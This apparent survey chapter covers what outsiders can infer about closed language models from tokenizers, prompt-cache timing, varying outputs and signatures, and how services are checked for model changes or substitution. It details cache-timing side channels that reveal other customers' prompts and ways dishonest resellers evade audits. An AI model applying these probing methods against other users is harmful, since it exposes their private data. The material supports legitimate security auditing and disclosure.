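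*SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* (Rumbelow and Watkins, 2023) first reported that GPT-2 and GPT-3 responded to " SolidGoldMagikarp" and many similar tokens with evasions, insults or unrelated words. By 14 February 2023, OpenAI appeared to have patched ChatGPT. A follow-up post, *SolidGoldMagikarp III*, found that the name belonged to a Reddit user and that another group of odd tokens, including "quickShipAvailable", came from the code behind shopping websites.

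The existence of these tokens shows that the strings were frequent in the tokenizer's sample. The model's errors on them suggest that OpenAI removed or replaced most of that text before training the model.

*Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) presents a systematic way to find under-trained tokens in models with published weights. In many models, training shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so the numbers that represent a token end up close to zero if the token never occurs. In OLMo, an open model whose developers had counted how often each token appeared in training, the size of these numbers closely tracked the counts, from tokens that never appeared to those that appeared billions of times. To confirm that the most suspicious tokens were under-trained, the researchers tested whether the model could repeat them. Severely under-trained tokens typically made up 0.1% to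 1% of a vocabulary.

More tokens can fail when a model and its tokenizer are trained on different data. GPT-NeoX-20B was trained on the same text as its tokenizer, and 10 of its 993 most suspicious tokens failed the test. OLMo uses the same tokenizer but was trained on different data, and 178 failed. The token " SolidGoldMagikarp" failed in two later models that used GPT-2's tokenizer, but it was not among the confirmed failures in GPT-2.

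An odd token may show only that the sample used to train the tokenizer contained one repetitive file. The developers of StarCoder2, an open model for programming, published their tokenizer's training data, so Land and Bartolo could trace its strangest tokens to their sources. Several long nonsense tokens came from a single document about the maximum length of variable names in Java, and some words in Swiss German dialect came from one file of solutions to a word game.

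The researchers couldn't inspect the weights of closed models, so they could only test whether a model could repeat suspicious strings. They took these strings from published tokenizers and from open models that used the same tokenizers. OpenAI's models before GPT-4o failed to repeat many of them. Claude 2.1 failed to repeat some tokens from Anthropic's published tokenizer, while the Claude 3 models repeated all of them, as one would expect if Anthropic had replaced the tokenizer.

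### Spam in GPT-4o's Chinese vocabulary

OpenAI published a new tokenizer with GPT-4o in May 2024, with about 200,000 tokens. Within days, Tianle Cai had listed its 100 longest Chinese tokens. MIT Technology Review reported that only three were phrases people use in everyday conversation and that the rest were expressions from gambling or pornography. The longest meant "free Japanese porn video to watch". Experts blamed poor data cleaning. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine's questions.

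Two versions of *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (2025) give different figures for the full vocabulary. An early version reported that pornography and gambling accounted for more than 40% of tokens with more than two Chinese characters, while the conference version reported more than 23%. Both found this vocabulary worse than those of the other models examined.

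These are shares of a list of tokens, not of the text. Spam sites repeat long phrases word for word, and BPE turns such phrases into long tokens, whereas ordinary writers vary their wording. Hayase estimates that Chinese made up only 0.8% of the tokenizer's data, so the spam needn't have been a large part of the whole.

The same paper also used tokens to estimate how much of the training data was about a given subject. BPE tends to create tokens for more frequent phrases earlier, so a token's position in the vocabulary gives a rough idea of how common the phrase was. The researchers checked this approach on public datasets, then estimated that web pages related to one Japanese adult-film actress made up around 0.5% of GPT-4o's training data. OpenAI has published nothing to check this against. The estimate also assumes that the model's training data resembles the tokenizer's. However, Land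 and Bartolo found that several of the advertising phrases behaved like under-trained tokens in GPT-4o, so OpenAI may have filtered out much of the spam after building the tokenizer.

### What the gpt-oss weights added

In 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, two models with published weights. Their model card, *gpt-oss*, briefly describes the training data as trillions of tokens of text focused on science, coding and general knowledge. It also confirms that the tokenizer extends the one used for GPT-4o.

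In *What GPT-oss Leaks About OpenAI's Training Data*, Lennart Finke looked for traces of the training data in the model's weights. Finke measured the length of each token's embedding vector, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. About 936 tokens had vectors with a length near 2, while the vectors of some common English tokens exceeded 200. The tokens with short vectors were reserved markers and bytes that valid text seldom or never contains, so they probably never occurred in training.

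The Chinese spam tokens did not fit this pattern. Many had lengths around 200, among the highest of all tokens outside the basic Latin alphabet, and Finke had no firm explanation. Finke therefore tested how several OpenAI models handled about 50 of the Chinese tokens with the greatest lengths, asking each model four times to translate each token and name its language. GPT-5 was right every time on 18 of the 49 tokens in the published results and wrong every time on 19. Claude 4, which has a different tokenizer, got all of them right.

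A correct translation is good evidence that the phrase occurred in GPT-5's training data, because the model receives the phrase as one token and can't work out its meaning from the characters. A wrong answer is weaker evidence that the phrase was absent, since a few occurrences might not have been enough for the model to learn its meaning.

Finke concluded that OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on phrases from adult websites, though not necessarily on the websites themselves. The phrases may have come from GitHub, a code-sharing site where some projects contain spam and others list phrases for moderators to block. The models tended to recognize phrases that were more common on GitHub, but the correlation was moderate, at 0.45, and could simply reflect how common each phrase is on the internet. Finke still thinks OpenAI could filter its training data better, assuming it doesn't want these phrases there.

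Only part of this needed open weights. The 936 unused tokens were visible only in the weights, which Finke also used to choose which of the 200,000 tokens to test. The vocabulary was already public, and the translation test used ordinary text replies from GPT-5, whose weights remain closed. Publishing one model's weights therefore made it easier to study another model with the same tokenizer.

### Publishing a tokenizer or only a counter

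Customers can estimate their bills with either a token counter like Anthropic's or a published tokenizer like OpenAI's, but the counter reveals much less. Anthropic published the tokenizer for Claude 1 and 2 but not later ones.

A published tokenizer reveals the vocabulary and usually the merge order. The vocabulary's size is also the number of rows in the output matrix. A token counter doesn't directly reveal the vocabulary or the merge order. For this reason, *The African Language Tax* (2026), a study of how much more speakers of African languages pay for the same content, left out Claude and Gemini and covered 11 tokenizers that researchers could inspect. Counts are enough to compare what the same text costs in two languages, so the paper slightly overstates the problem when it argues that an independent audit is impossible without the vocabulary. But counts don't show how the tokenizer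 splits words or why one language needs more tokens.

A provider could also publish the vocabulary but keep the merge order secret. *Train It and Forget It* (2025) argues that a model can run without the merge list, which contains more information than the vocabulary alone. But Hayase and colleagues note that anyone can rebuild the list from the vocabulary if the tokens are numbered in order of creation, so the provider would also have to shuffle the numbers. Even that would hide only the mix of data, since Jain and colleagues still found evidence about individual datasets under every defense they tested, including randomized merge order and the removal of rare tokens.

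### Attempts to reconstruct Claude's tokenizer

Soon after Claude 3's release in 2024, Rando and Tramèr recovered part of what Anthropic had withheld about its tokenizer, as they describe in *The Worst (But Only) Claude 3 Tokenizer*. The service sent its replies one token at a time, so the network traffic showed where each token ended. This told them how Claude split a particular text into tokens but didn't give them the whole vocabulary.

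Two later projects used Anthropic's counter to build lists of tokens, so that people could count tokens without contacting Anthropic. *Reverse-Engineering an Offline Estimator for Anthropic's Token Counter* reports 36,495 confirmed tokens, and *ah-ah-ah v0.1.0*, a software release note credited to Claude, reports 38,360. The first project's estimates matched the official count to within about 1% on English prose and 4% to 5% on code. Both projects were less reliable on languages other than English.

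About 93% of the tokens in the first list came from checking the vocabularies of other companies' published tokenizers. That figure mostly reflects where the project looked, though there is probably some truth to the report's interpretation that tokenizers trained on similar text end up with similar vocabularies. Tokens that only Claude has would reveal the most about Anthropic's data, but they were much harder to find.

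The reconstructions also lack the merge order, so nobody can use them to estimate the mix of training data the way Hayase's group did for Claude 1 and 2. They help predict bills but have revealed almost nothing about Anthropic's training data.

### What changes in token counts showed

A token counter can reveal when a provider replaces its tokenizer, because the count for the same text changes. In April 2026, Anthropic announced such a change in *Claude Opus 4.7* and warned that the same input could produce up to 1.35 times as many tokens. Willison (2026), who maintains a tool for comparing the counts, believed Opus 4.7 was the first model with a changed tokenizer since Anthropic began offering the counter for its current line of models.

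The change mattered to customers because the price per token stayed the same. Summerville's *Opus 4.7's New Tokenizer* studied customers who had switched from the previous version on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers. Their costs rose by 12% to 27%, except on short prompts. Later counts suggest that Anthropic kept the new tokenizer. Playcode's *Real price of frontier models* (2026), a blog post from a software company, compared token counts with bills in September and found that Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 used the same one. On identical code files, Anthropic's tokenizer produced 1.36 to 1.73 times as many tokens as OpenAI's.

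These ratios don't show what changed in Anthropic's data. A smaller vocabulary, a larger share of the vocabulary for other languages, or new rules for splitting text into words before any merging would also raise the counts. Nor does a new tokenizer show how much of the model is new.

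## What shared servers reveal through timing and varying outputs

A tokenizer splits the same text the same way every time, but the servers that run a closed model are less predictable because many customers share them. If someone sends the same question twice, the second reply may start sooner or use different words. Researchers have used the speed of replies to find out which customers share stored prompts, and in one case to infer a model's design. Changes in wording have proved much weaker evidence.

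### Why one customer's results depend on the others

A graphics processor has to fetch a model's weights from memory at every step, and it can use them for many requests almost as easily as for one. Servers therefore group requests from different customers into a batch and process them together. *InputSnatch* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2024) explains that this lets the same machines handle more traffic. The size of the batch depends on who else is using the service at the time, which a customer can't see or control.

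Prompt caching also saves money. OpenAI's guide explains that the service stores the "keys" and "values" that the attention layers calculate for each token and use when processing later tokens. It can reuse them only if a later request begins with exactly the same tokens. If a company puts the same 9,000 tokens of instructions before every 1,000-token question, the model only has to process the last 1,000 tokens of each request after the first. OpenAI charges up to 95% less for the reused tokens, and the reply starts sooner.

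The cached numbers stay on individual machines, and OpenAI picks a machine partly by how busy each one is, so a repeated prompt can be fast one time and slow the next. Caching also complicates the timing method Ellis and colleagues used to estimate depth, because a model that skips most of its computation looks smaller than it is.

### An audit of 17 providers

Some providers cache prompts without announcing it, and others don't say which customers share a cache. *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 providers in September and October 2024 to find out whether they cached prompts and which customers shared the caches.

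For each provider, the researchers compared response times for new random texts, which no cache could contain, with response times for texts that began with text they had already sent, either from the same account or from another account they controlled. Without a cache, both sets of times should follow the same distribution.

The researchers compared them with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. Let F(t) be the share of replies that arrive within time t. The test finds the largest gap between the two sets:

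D = max over t of [F_repeated(t) − F_new(t)]

If 60% of replies to prompts with repeated beginnings arrived within 50 milliseconds and only 5% of other replies did, D, the largest gap between the two shares at any cutoff time, would be at least 0.55. Gu and colleagues counted a gap as evidence of caching only if a service without a cache would produce one that large less than once in 100 million tests.

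The tests detected caching at eight providers, seven of which shared a cache among all their customers. Five of the seven shared caches were for Meta's open Llama models, served by Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, Perplexity and Replicate. The other two were for OpenAI's embedding model text-embedding-3-small, sold by OpenAI and Microsoft's Azure. None was for a closed chat model. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku shared caches only within an organization, meaning a group of users with a common billing account. Both companies had documented this, so the result is a useful check on the method.

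A negative result from this test is weaker evidence than a positive one. DeepSeek had a documented cache, and its API reported how many tokens it had reused, but Gu and colleagues found no difference in its response times. Shortly before, in August 2024, Song, Pang and colleagues had seen faster replies to repeated requests at seven of 11 services, including DeepSeek (*The Early Bird Catches the Leak*, 2024). They don't mention using separate accounts, so the survey shows that the services reused earlier work, but not that different users shared a cache.

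Song and colleagues measured a clear timing difference for GPT-4o mini in August, but it was no longer stable by late December, even though OpenAI's API still reported cache hits. *CacheSolidarity* (2026) finds that the strength of the timing signal depends on system load, hardware, model size and the length of the shared beginning. Any of these might explain the disagreement over DeepSeek.

### What a fast reply showed about an embedding model

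Gu and colleagues also concluded that text-embedding-3-small is a decoder-only version of the Transformer, the standard design for language models. They reasoned from the fact that a cache can reuse work on the opening of a text only if later words can't change that work. A decoder-only model represents "The bank" identically in "The bank flooded" and "The bank lent", because it processes each word using only the text up to that point. In a two-way encoder such as BERT, "flooded" and "lent" would each change the representation of "bank", so work stored from one sentence would be wrong for the other.

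This reasoning is sound for ordinary Transformers, but other networks, such as recurrent ones, also process text in one direction, so the conclusion depends on the assumption, which Gu and colleagues state, that OpenAI's model is a Transformer. A provider could also reuse slightly inaccurate results, as some experimental caches do, but that would be a strange choice for an embedding endpoint because customers compare vectors made at different times.

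The argument also depends on the endpoint having reused its computation for shared openings. Replies came faster when a text began the same way as an earlier one but ended differently, and the probability of such a gap without a cache was about 4 in 10¹⁵. A service that stored finished embeddings and returned them for similar texts would also be fast, but here a different ending produced a different vector, which rules that out. Azure's endpoint for the same model showed the same speed-up.

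OpenAI has not confirmed the conclusion, but its earlier embedding models, from 2022, make it more believable. They used the vector of a token at the end of the text, which is the only position in a decoder-only model that can draw on the whole text.

Embedding endpoints from Cohere, Google and Mistral showed no speed-up, but this doesn't reveal their models' design, because a provider that doesn't cache prompts would give the same result with any design.

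Giving each customer a separate cache would not stop this leak either, because customers can run the test on their own texts. Gu and colleagues suggest that a provider who wants to prevent it could turn caching off or delay the fast replies so they take as long as the slow ones. The delay would still save the provider computation, but customers would no longer get faster replies.

### What a shared cache exposes about other customers

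Checking a shared cache for another customer's prompt doesn't identify the sender, and it works only until the stored copy expires. In 2024, Zheng and colleagues listed cache lifetimes ranging from five minutes at Anthropic to days at DeepSeek. The person checking must already have the beginning of the prompt.

Even this can be damaging. Song and colleagues point out that knowing a certain document had passed through a law firm's software could reveal the firm's part in a merger. To test the risk, they built a document summarizer on DeepSeek's API. DeepSeek kept different accounts apart, but the summarizer sent every user's documents through one account, as such applications commonly do. One test user could tell which of 200 known documents another had submitted, with an average accuracy of 89%.

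Learning text that one doesn't already have is much harder. Gu and colleagues could not do it in practice, though they left open that others might. Zheng and colleagues report more success in narrow conditions. In a test system for medical questions, where every prompt followed a fixed template, they recovered the exact name of the disease 62% of the time.

Sun, Cai and colleagues (*KeyPooling*, 2026) recovered eight consecutive pieces of a text they had planted on one commercial service. The text carried 16 bits of information, about as much as two ordinary characters. This shows that recovery is possible on a live service, but not that someone's correspondence could be read this way.

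Timing is often unnecessary for these checks, because many APIs report how many tokens came from the cache. Customers need that number to understand their bills. A provider that only disguised its response times would therefore still reveal cache hits. Keeping customers' caches separate is more reliable.

### Which services now keep caches apart

Gu and colleagues told the affected providers about their findings in October 2024 and gave them at least 60 days before publishing. At least five providers made changes, and OpenAI separated the caches on its embedding endpoint before the paper appeared.

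*CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) checked OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks again in November and December 2025. All three kept different accounts' caches separate when customers used the providers directly. Fireworks shows the clearest progress, because Gu's group had found it sharing a cache among all customers a year earlier.

Fahey then sent the same kinds of requests through the gateway service OpenRouter and found that customers' caches were no longer fully separate. By default, OpenRouter signs in to each provider with its own credentials, so the provider treats all of OpenRouter's customers as one organization. On Groq, every test between two OpenRouter accounts produced a cache hit. On Fireworks, response times gave strong evidence of sharing. On OpenAI, only 4.8% of tests produced a hit, but the texts were random, so even a few hits mean the accounts were not fully separate. Fahey found no sharing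 when customers supplied their own credentials for the provider.

Fahey tested only one model per provider, and the timing evidence was inconsistent. On Groq, replies that used the cache took longer on average (0.77 seconds) than those that didn't (0.46 seconds). OpenAI's response times did not differ significantly between cached and uncached replies, even within one account, where the reported token counts confirmed that the cache was working. The finding that OpenAI keeps accounts' caches separate therefore rests mainly on those counts. Fahey also writes that Gu's group showed that reconstructing other people's prompts was feasible, but the group had reported failing to do so.

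Sun and colleagues found the same weakness in software that companies use to run their own gateways. They tested five open-source gateways with OpenAI and Anthropic. None gave each customer separate credentials by default, and with shared credentials all five let one customer's requests hit another's cache. On OpenRouter, they found cache sharing between accounts for 12 of 28 models. The other 16 may also share caches, because a request can miss a shared cache if it goes to a different machine or the stored copy has expired.

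| Service | Gu's audit, 2024 | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI chat models | Separate for each organization | Separate in Fahey's tests and in OpenAI's current guide |
| OpenAI embedding endpoint | Shared by all customers | Separated after Gu's report |
| Anthropic | Separate for each organization | Also separate for each workspace on some platforms, according to Anthropic |
| Fireworks | Shared by all customers | Separate in late 2025 |
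| Groq | No caching detected | Separate in late 2025 |
| OpenRouter with its own credentials | Not tested | Shared on all three providers in late 2025 and for 12 of 28 models in 2026 |

A gateway can't always fix this by getting more credentials. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* says the company's own API separates caches by workspace, a subdivision of an organization. Sun and colleagues note that an organization can have at most 100 workspaces, so a gateway with more than 100 customers would have to put some of them in the same workspace.

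The alternative is to label each customer's requests separately. OpenAI's guide now recommends an optional key for this and says it helps prevent customers from probing each other's caches. In 2025, Fahey described the key as only a hint about which machine to use, which did not guarantee separation. Neither Fahey nor the guide reports a test of how well it now works.

Separate caches reduce reuse, but the loss seems modest. Gu and colleagues expected little loss because strangers rarely send long texts with the same beginning. *CacheSolidarity* cites data that partly contradict this, with up to 30% of requests sharing a beginning with another user's. Much of this overlap may be harmless, since popular coding tools put the same public instructions before every request. Sun and colleagues modeled a cache that shares such instructions between users and separates everything after them. It kept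 most of the savings and raised costs by only 1.7% to 2.5%.

### What GPT-4's varying answers did not prove

In 2023, people noticed that GPT-4 gave different answers to the same question even at temperature zero. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its tokens. At zero, it should always pick the highest-scoring token and so give the same answer each time. Some observers took the variation as a sign that GPT-4 was a mixture-of-experts model.

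In some models, a layer contains alternative parts called experts, and each token is sent to only some of them. Some systems limit how many tokens each expert accepts from one batch, so that none becomes overloaded. Once an expert is full, further tokens go to another expert or skip the step. One customer's tokens could therefore take a different route depending on what other customers had sent in the same batch, and the answer could change.

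This could have happened in GPT-4, but the observers already had a reason to expect a mixture of experts. *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* (Patel and Wong, 2023) had described GPT-4 that way in a July 2023 newsletter, before the argument from varying answers appeared, so the argument was not an independent discovery.

In 2025 the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published an explanation for varying outputs that doesn't depend on a mixture-of-experts design. According to the summary in LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), the largest source of variation is the changing batch size, the number of requests processed together. A model adds up long lists of numbers, and the software splits these sums into blocks differently depending on the batch size. Computers round after each addition, so the order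 of the additions can change the total.

Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 10 and four copies of 0.04. If it starts with 10, each addition gives 10.04, which rounds back to 10.0. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 0.16, and the total of 10.16 rounds to 10.2. Now suppose this sum is the score of one token and a rival token scores 10.1. The rival wins only if the computer starts with 10. The rest of the two replies may then differ completely, because every later token depends on the ones already chosen.

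Thinking Machines replaced the operations whose results varied with batch size with versions that give the same result for any batch size. These operations include matrix multiplication and attention, which dense models also use. LMSYS, the group behind the open-source serving software SGLang, then built on this work to offer repeatable outputs.

Varying answers are weak evidence for a mixture of experts, because a dense model on a busy server would probably give varying answers too. Suppose someone gives GPT-4 a 50% chance of being a mixture of experts, and expects varying answers from 95% of mixture-of-experts services and 90% of dense ones. Seeing GPT-4's answers vary should raise that chance only to about 51%. Much more variation than other models show might be better evidence, but the amount also depends on traffic, hardware and how often two tokens have nearly equal scores.

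The 2025 explanation doesn't show that GPT-4 was dense. Nobody outside OpenAI can check which mechanism made GPT-4's answers vary, and both may have contributed. The newsletter's account of the design may well be right, but the varying answers are almost no evidence for it.

Variation in outputs can reveal details about the servers, especially when matched with response times. In one published run, Gu and colleagues sent the same text to text-embedding-3-small 25 times and got six different vectors. Fifteen replies contained the same vector and took 76 to 124 milliseconds. Another six shared a second, very slightly different vector and took only 32 to 39 milliseconds, which indicates a cache hit. The remaining four each contained a unique vector, and two of them were unusually slow.

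An embedding endpoint doesn't pick tokens at random, so something else in the system must have caused the differences. Gu and colleagues suspect that OpenAI cached work in a less precise number format, and that some of the odd replies came from a different type of graphics processor. OpenAI hasn't confirmed either explanation, but both fit the timing, and neither would involve changing the model's weights.

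OpenAI warns that identical requests may produce different outputs when caching is used, while Anthropic promises that caching doesn't change its replies. Gu and colleagues didn't compare Claude's replies with and without caching, so their results don't contradict Anthropic's promise.

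## Identifying a model and detecting changes to it

With enough outputs, outsiders can often tell whether a service's model has changed, and sometimes which model the service is running. This is probably the best use they have found for the signals described so far. A single odd reply doesn't show that the provider has changed anything, because outputs can vary while the model stays the same.

### Why safety researchers need to know which model they tested

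The results of a safety evaluation may no longer hold if the provider later retrains the model or edits the hidden instructions that come before each message. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne et al., 2026) lists some recent cases. In 2025, xAI's Grok ran on the social network X with altered instructions three times, because of rogue employees or faulty updates. The same year, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic degraded Claude's replies for weeks before anyone detected them. At the worst point, the bugs affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

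Researchers can also test the wrong model from the start. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, often in countries where the official service is unavailable. They found 17 of these services in the code behind 187 research papers, 116 of which had passed peer review. They then tested 24 endpoints at three of the services, each endpoint being one model sold by one service. Eleven failed a fingerprint test, which compares a model's answers with those of known models, and three more gave suspicious results.

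The shadow endpoints also differed from the official model in safety tests, where some scored lower for harmful replies and others scored nearly twice as high. On a medical exam, Gemini 2.5 Flash got 84% right through Google and about 37% through the resellers.

Zhang and colleagues don't treat a failed fingerprint test as proof of fraud, and their results don't cover the other 14 services. But whatever the reason for the mismatch, a reader of one of those 187 papers can't be sure that the published results describe the model the paper names.

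### What a change in the outputs can mean

Because of the softmax bottleneck, a model's logits all lie in a limited subspace set by its output matrix. Finlayson and colleagues realized in 2024 that this subspace could identify a model as well as reveal its width.

In the toy model of width one, the output matrix is (1, 2, −1), so every list of logits lies on the line of multiples of (1, 2, −1). If a new hidden prompt changes the hidden state from 2 to 3, the logits change from (2, 4, −2) to (3, 6, −3), which is on the same line. If training changes the output matrix to (1, 2, 0), the model can produce (2, 4, 0), which was impossible before, so an outsider who sees that list knows that the output matrix has changed.

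The researchers proposed reading changes as follows:

| What the outsider observes | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The same logits | No update |
| Different logits in the same subspace | A new hidden prompt, or training that left the output matrix alone |
| A low-rank change, which moves the subspace in only a few directions | A LoRA update |
| A wholly new subspace | Training of the full model |

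LoRA fine-tunes a model with little compute by adding a small correction to its weight matrices and leaving the original weights fixed. The researchers suggested that outsiders might be able to recognize such a correction, but left finding an efficient method to others. Such a method would work only if the developer had applied LoRA to the output matrix. Developers can apply it to the attention layers alone, in which case the subspace wouldn't change.

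The researchers tested only whether a subspace identifies a model. A list of logits from one training checkpoint of Pythia-70M, a small open model, lay in that checkpoint's subspace but not in those of the checkpoints just before and after it. The explanations in the table come from the mathematics, and nobody checked them against real updates to a commercial model.

The table is also a poor guide to how much a model's behavior has changed. If a developer retrained every layer except the last, the model's behavior could go from cautious to reckless while the subspace stayed the same. A single small training step that updated the output matrix would move the subspace, but users might not notice any difference in the answers.

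A match is better evidence than a mismatch. Suppose a company is suspected of selling an open model under its own name when the license forbids commercial use. If the product's subspace matches the open model's, the company has almost certainly copied it. A mismatch doesn't rule out copying, because the company may have fine-tuned the model slightly to avoid detection.

### A signature that is hard to forge

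Someone who has collected enough of a model's outputs to find their subspace can easily invent new lists of logits that lie in it and pass them off as the model's. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2026) describes a signature that is much harder to fake.

It uses the ellipsoid that forms because models rescale, or normalize, their hidden states before the output matrix stretches them. Take a model of width two whose hidden states have length 1, so that they lie on a circle, and suppose the output matrix turns a hidden state (h₁, h₂) into the three logits 3h₁, h₂ and h₁ + h₂. The hidden state (0.6, 0.8) gives the logits (1.8, 0.8, 1.4). Every output of this model satisfies two equations:

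z₃ = z₁/3 + z₂

(z₁/3)² + z₂² = 1

The equation for z₃ describes a plane, which is the usual softmax bottleneck. The equation with the squares restricts the outputs to an ellipse in that plane, because the output matrix has stretched the circle. A forger who knows only the plane might invent the list (1.8, 0.5, 1.1), which lies in the plane. But the squares add up to 0.61 instead of 1, so the model can't have produced it.

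Nearly all current language models have this normalization step, so each has its own ellipse, with as many dimensions as the model is wide. The researchers tested this on open models from the OLMo, Llama, Qwen and gpt-oss families. They adjusted each model's outputs to lie in the other models' subspaces, as a forger would, and measured their distance from each ellipse. The outputs were always closest to their true source's ellipse, by several orders of magnitude, even when the alternative was a slightly earlier version of the same model.

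To forge an output, someone would first have to find the ellipse. For a model of width d, the equation of the ellipse has d(d + 3)/2 unknowns, and each output provides only one constraint on them. Finding the ellipse for a model of width 4,096 would therefore take about 8.4 million outputs, while finding the model's subspace takes only about 4,096.

Solving for the unknowns is even harder, because the time grows with the sixth power of the width, so doubling the width takes 64 times as long. The researchers estimated that the outputs needed from OpenAI's small babbage-002 would cost about $1,000 and that fitting its ellipse would take four years on their machine. For a model with 70 billion parameters at GPT-4 Turbo's prices, the estimates were $16 million and 16,000 years. They had timed the fitting only up to a width of 256, warned that the longer times were rough guesses, and couldn't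 rule out a faster method.

They propose using the ellipse as a secret key, which the provider would give to a trusted third party, such as a body named by law. If a user sued over a harmful reply and the provider denied producing it, the third party could check whether the logprobs lay on the ellipse, without seeing the prompt or most of the model's weights.

The proposal has several weaknesses:

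- The user would need logprobs for the disputed reply, and the most capable models no longer return any.
- Each check covers one token. A forger could save genuine lists of logprobs from many replies and splice them into a reply the model never gave. The researchers suggest using prompt-recovery methods to check that the lists fit together.
- A provider can remove the signature by slightly altering the outputs or the weights.
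- Anyone who holds the ellipse can forge outputs, including the third party.

A valid signature would show where a reply came from, but safety researchers could not use it to confirm that the model still behaved as it did when they tested it. The ellipse depends only on the last layer and the normalization before it, so a model with a new hidden prompt or retrained earlier layers could still produce valid signatures.

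### Watching a service for changes

An outsider can detect a change by comparing what a service returns today with what it returned last month, or with the output of a trusted copy of the model, without having to find a subspace or an ellipse.

In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin tested whether two sources were serving the same model, using only the text they returned. They collected many replies to the same prompts from each source and counted how often pairs of replies had the same token in the same position. If replies matched more often within each source than between the two, the sources probably differed. With an average of ten replies per prompt, the test caught a typical alteration, such as a hidden watermark or weights compressed into fewer bits, about 77% of the time. In the summer of 2024, they compared 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models with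 the weights Meta had published, and 11 differed. Some were further from Meta's version than a different model would have been.

Each of these audits cost less than a dollar, but hourly audits of hundreds of endpoints would be expensive. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, found a much cheaper method for services that return logprobs. They repeatedly send the same very short prompt, ask for one token and record the logprobs that come with it. For each of the n tokens listed, they compare its average logprob in an earlier period, a, with its average in a later one, b:

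S = (|a₁ − b₁| + … + |aₙ − bₙ|) / n

Suppose three tokens had average logprobs of −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41 last week and −0.51, −1.20 and −2.30 this week. The absolute differences are 0.10, 0.21 and 0.11, so their average, S, is 0.14. To test whether chance could explain this, the researchers repeatedly mix the replies from both weeks and split them at random into two groups. If only 3 in 1,000 random splits give an S of 0.14 or more, the service has probably changed.

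They tested the method on 290 altered versions of five open models. It could detect a single step of fine-tuning on one conversation, or the removal of about one weight in a thousand. Fine-tuning with LoRA was harder to detect with every method they tried. The prompt didn't need to be related to the alterations, and wasn't, because training usually shifts all of a model's weights a little. Gao's group likewise found that training a model on code changed how it continued Wikipedia articles.

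Hourly checks of 189 live endpoints from ten providers, run for a total of over four months between June and December 2025, found 37 suspected changes. Thirty-four involved models with published weights, which customers might expect to be the most stable. OpenAI's 19 endpoints showed no changes, and xAI's 14 showed one.

The test behind these figures was less sensitive than the laboratory results suggest. To avoid false alarms, the researchers counted a change only if S exceeded 1, meaning the average token had become at least 2.7 times more or less likely. This threshold would almost certainly have missed a single step of fine-tuning, so the result for OpenAI rules out large changes on those endpoints but not small ones.

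Nobody has confirmed the 37 changes either. The researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, though Nebius added that it made changes regularly. The test also can't distinguish a retrained model from new software or different chips.

### The same check without logprobs

About 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter returned logprobs. For the rest, their 2026 paper introduces B3IT, which needs only the output text. It looks for prompts where the two most likely next tokens are almost equally likely. At temperature zero, the service sometimes returns one token and sometimes the other because of tiny variations between servers. Even a slight change to the model usually makes one token clearly more likely, and the service then returns only that one.

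The arithmetic shows why low temperatures help. If one token's logit is higher than another's by g, the model prefers it at temperature T by odds of

exp(g / T) to 1

Suppose two tokens have equal logits, and an update raises one of the logits by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, the odds of the model choosing that token over the other become 1.01 to 1, and an observer would need hundreds of thousands of replies to notice the change. At a temperature of 0.001, the odds become about 22,000 to 1, and a handful of replies is enough.

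The table compares how well the methods detect small changes in open models. The score is the probability that a test rates a changed model as more suspicious than an unchanged one, so guessing would score 0.5. The costs are for a year of hourly checks at OpenAI's prices for GPT-4.1.

| Test | Needs | Score | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | Logprobs | 0.92 | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions | Text | 0.88 | $332 |
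| Model Equality Testing | Text | 0.67 | $146 |
| Model Equality Testing at temperature zero | Text | 0.88 | $67 |
| B3IT | Text | 0.90 | $2.20 |

The last two rows come from the 2026 paper, which used nine models instead of five, so small differences between them and the other rows mean little. Chance could also explain why logprob tracking was more accurate than the algebra questions, but not why it cost less.

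Chauvin and colleagues then used B3IT on 53 live endpoints for 23 days and detected eight lasting changes. The changelog of the provider Together AI confirmed one of them. On 29 January 2026, the company began redirecting requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a newer 14-billion-parameter one.

The tests excluded expensive endpoints, so they provide little evidence about the leading closed models. B3IT also requires access to the first word the model produces, and it failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning. GPT-6 Astra always reasons before it answers and returns no logprobs, so both methods may fail on it.

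### Catching a substituted model

A reseller that swaps in a cheaper model is easier to catch because the auditor can buy access to the genuine model from its developer and compare the two. But the reseller also has a reason to cheat the test.

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) studied how a dishonest provider could escape detection in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*. Serving a compressed version of the model was often enough. Software trained to recognize models by their writing style was right only about 50% of the time when distinguishing compressed models from the originals. Asking the model to identify itself didn't help, since models can rarely state their own size and a hidden prompt can tell them to give another name. When the provider substituted a compressed model for only a fifth of requests, Model Equality Testing did no better than chance.

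They considered logprobs the strongest evidence available from software, but still insufficient. The values vary with the hardware, and their version of the check required the genuine weights, which outsiders don't have for a closed model. Logprob tracking avoids that requirement by comparing a service's current logprobs with its earlier ones, but it can't show whether the service was running the claimed model when tracking began.

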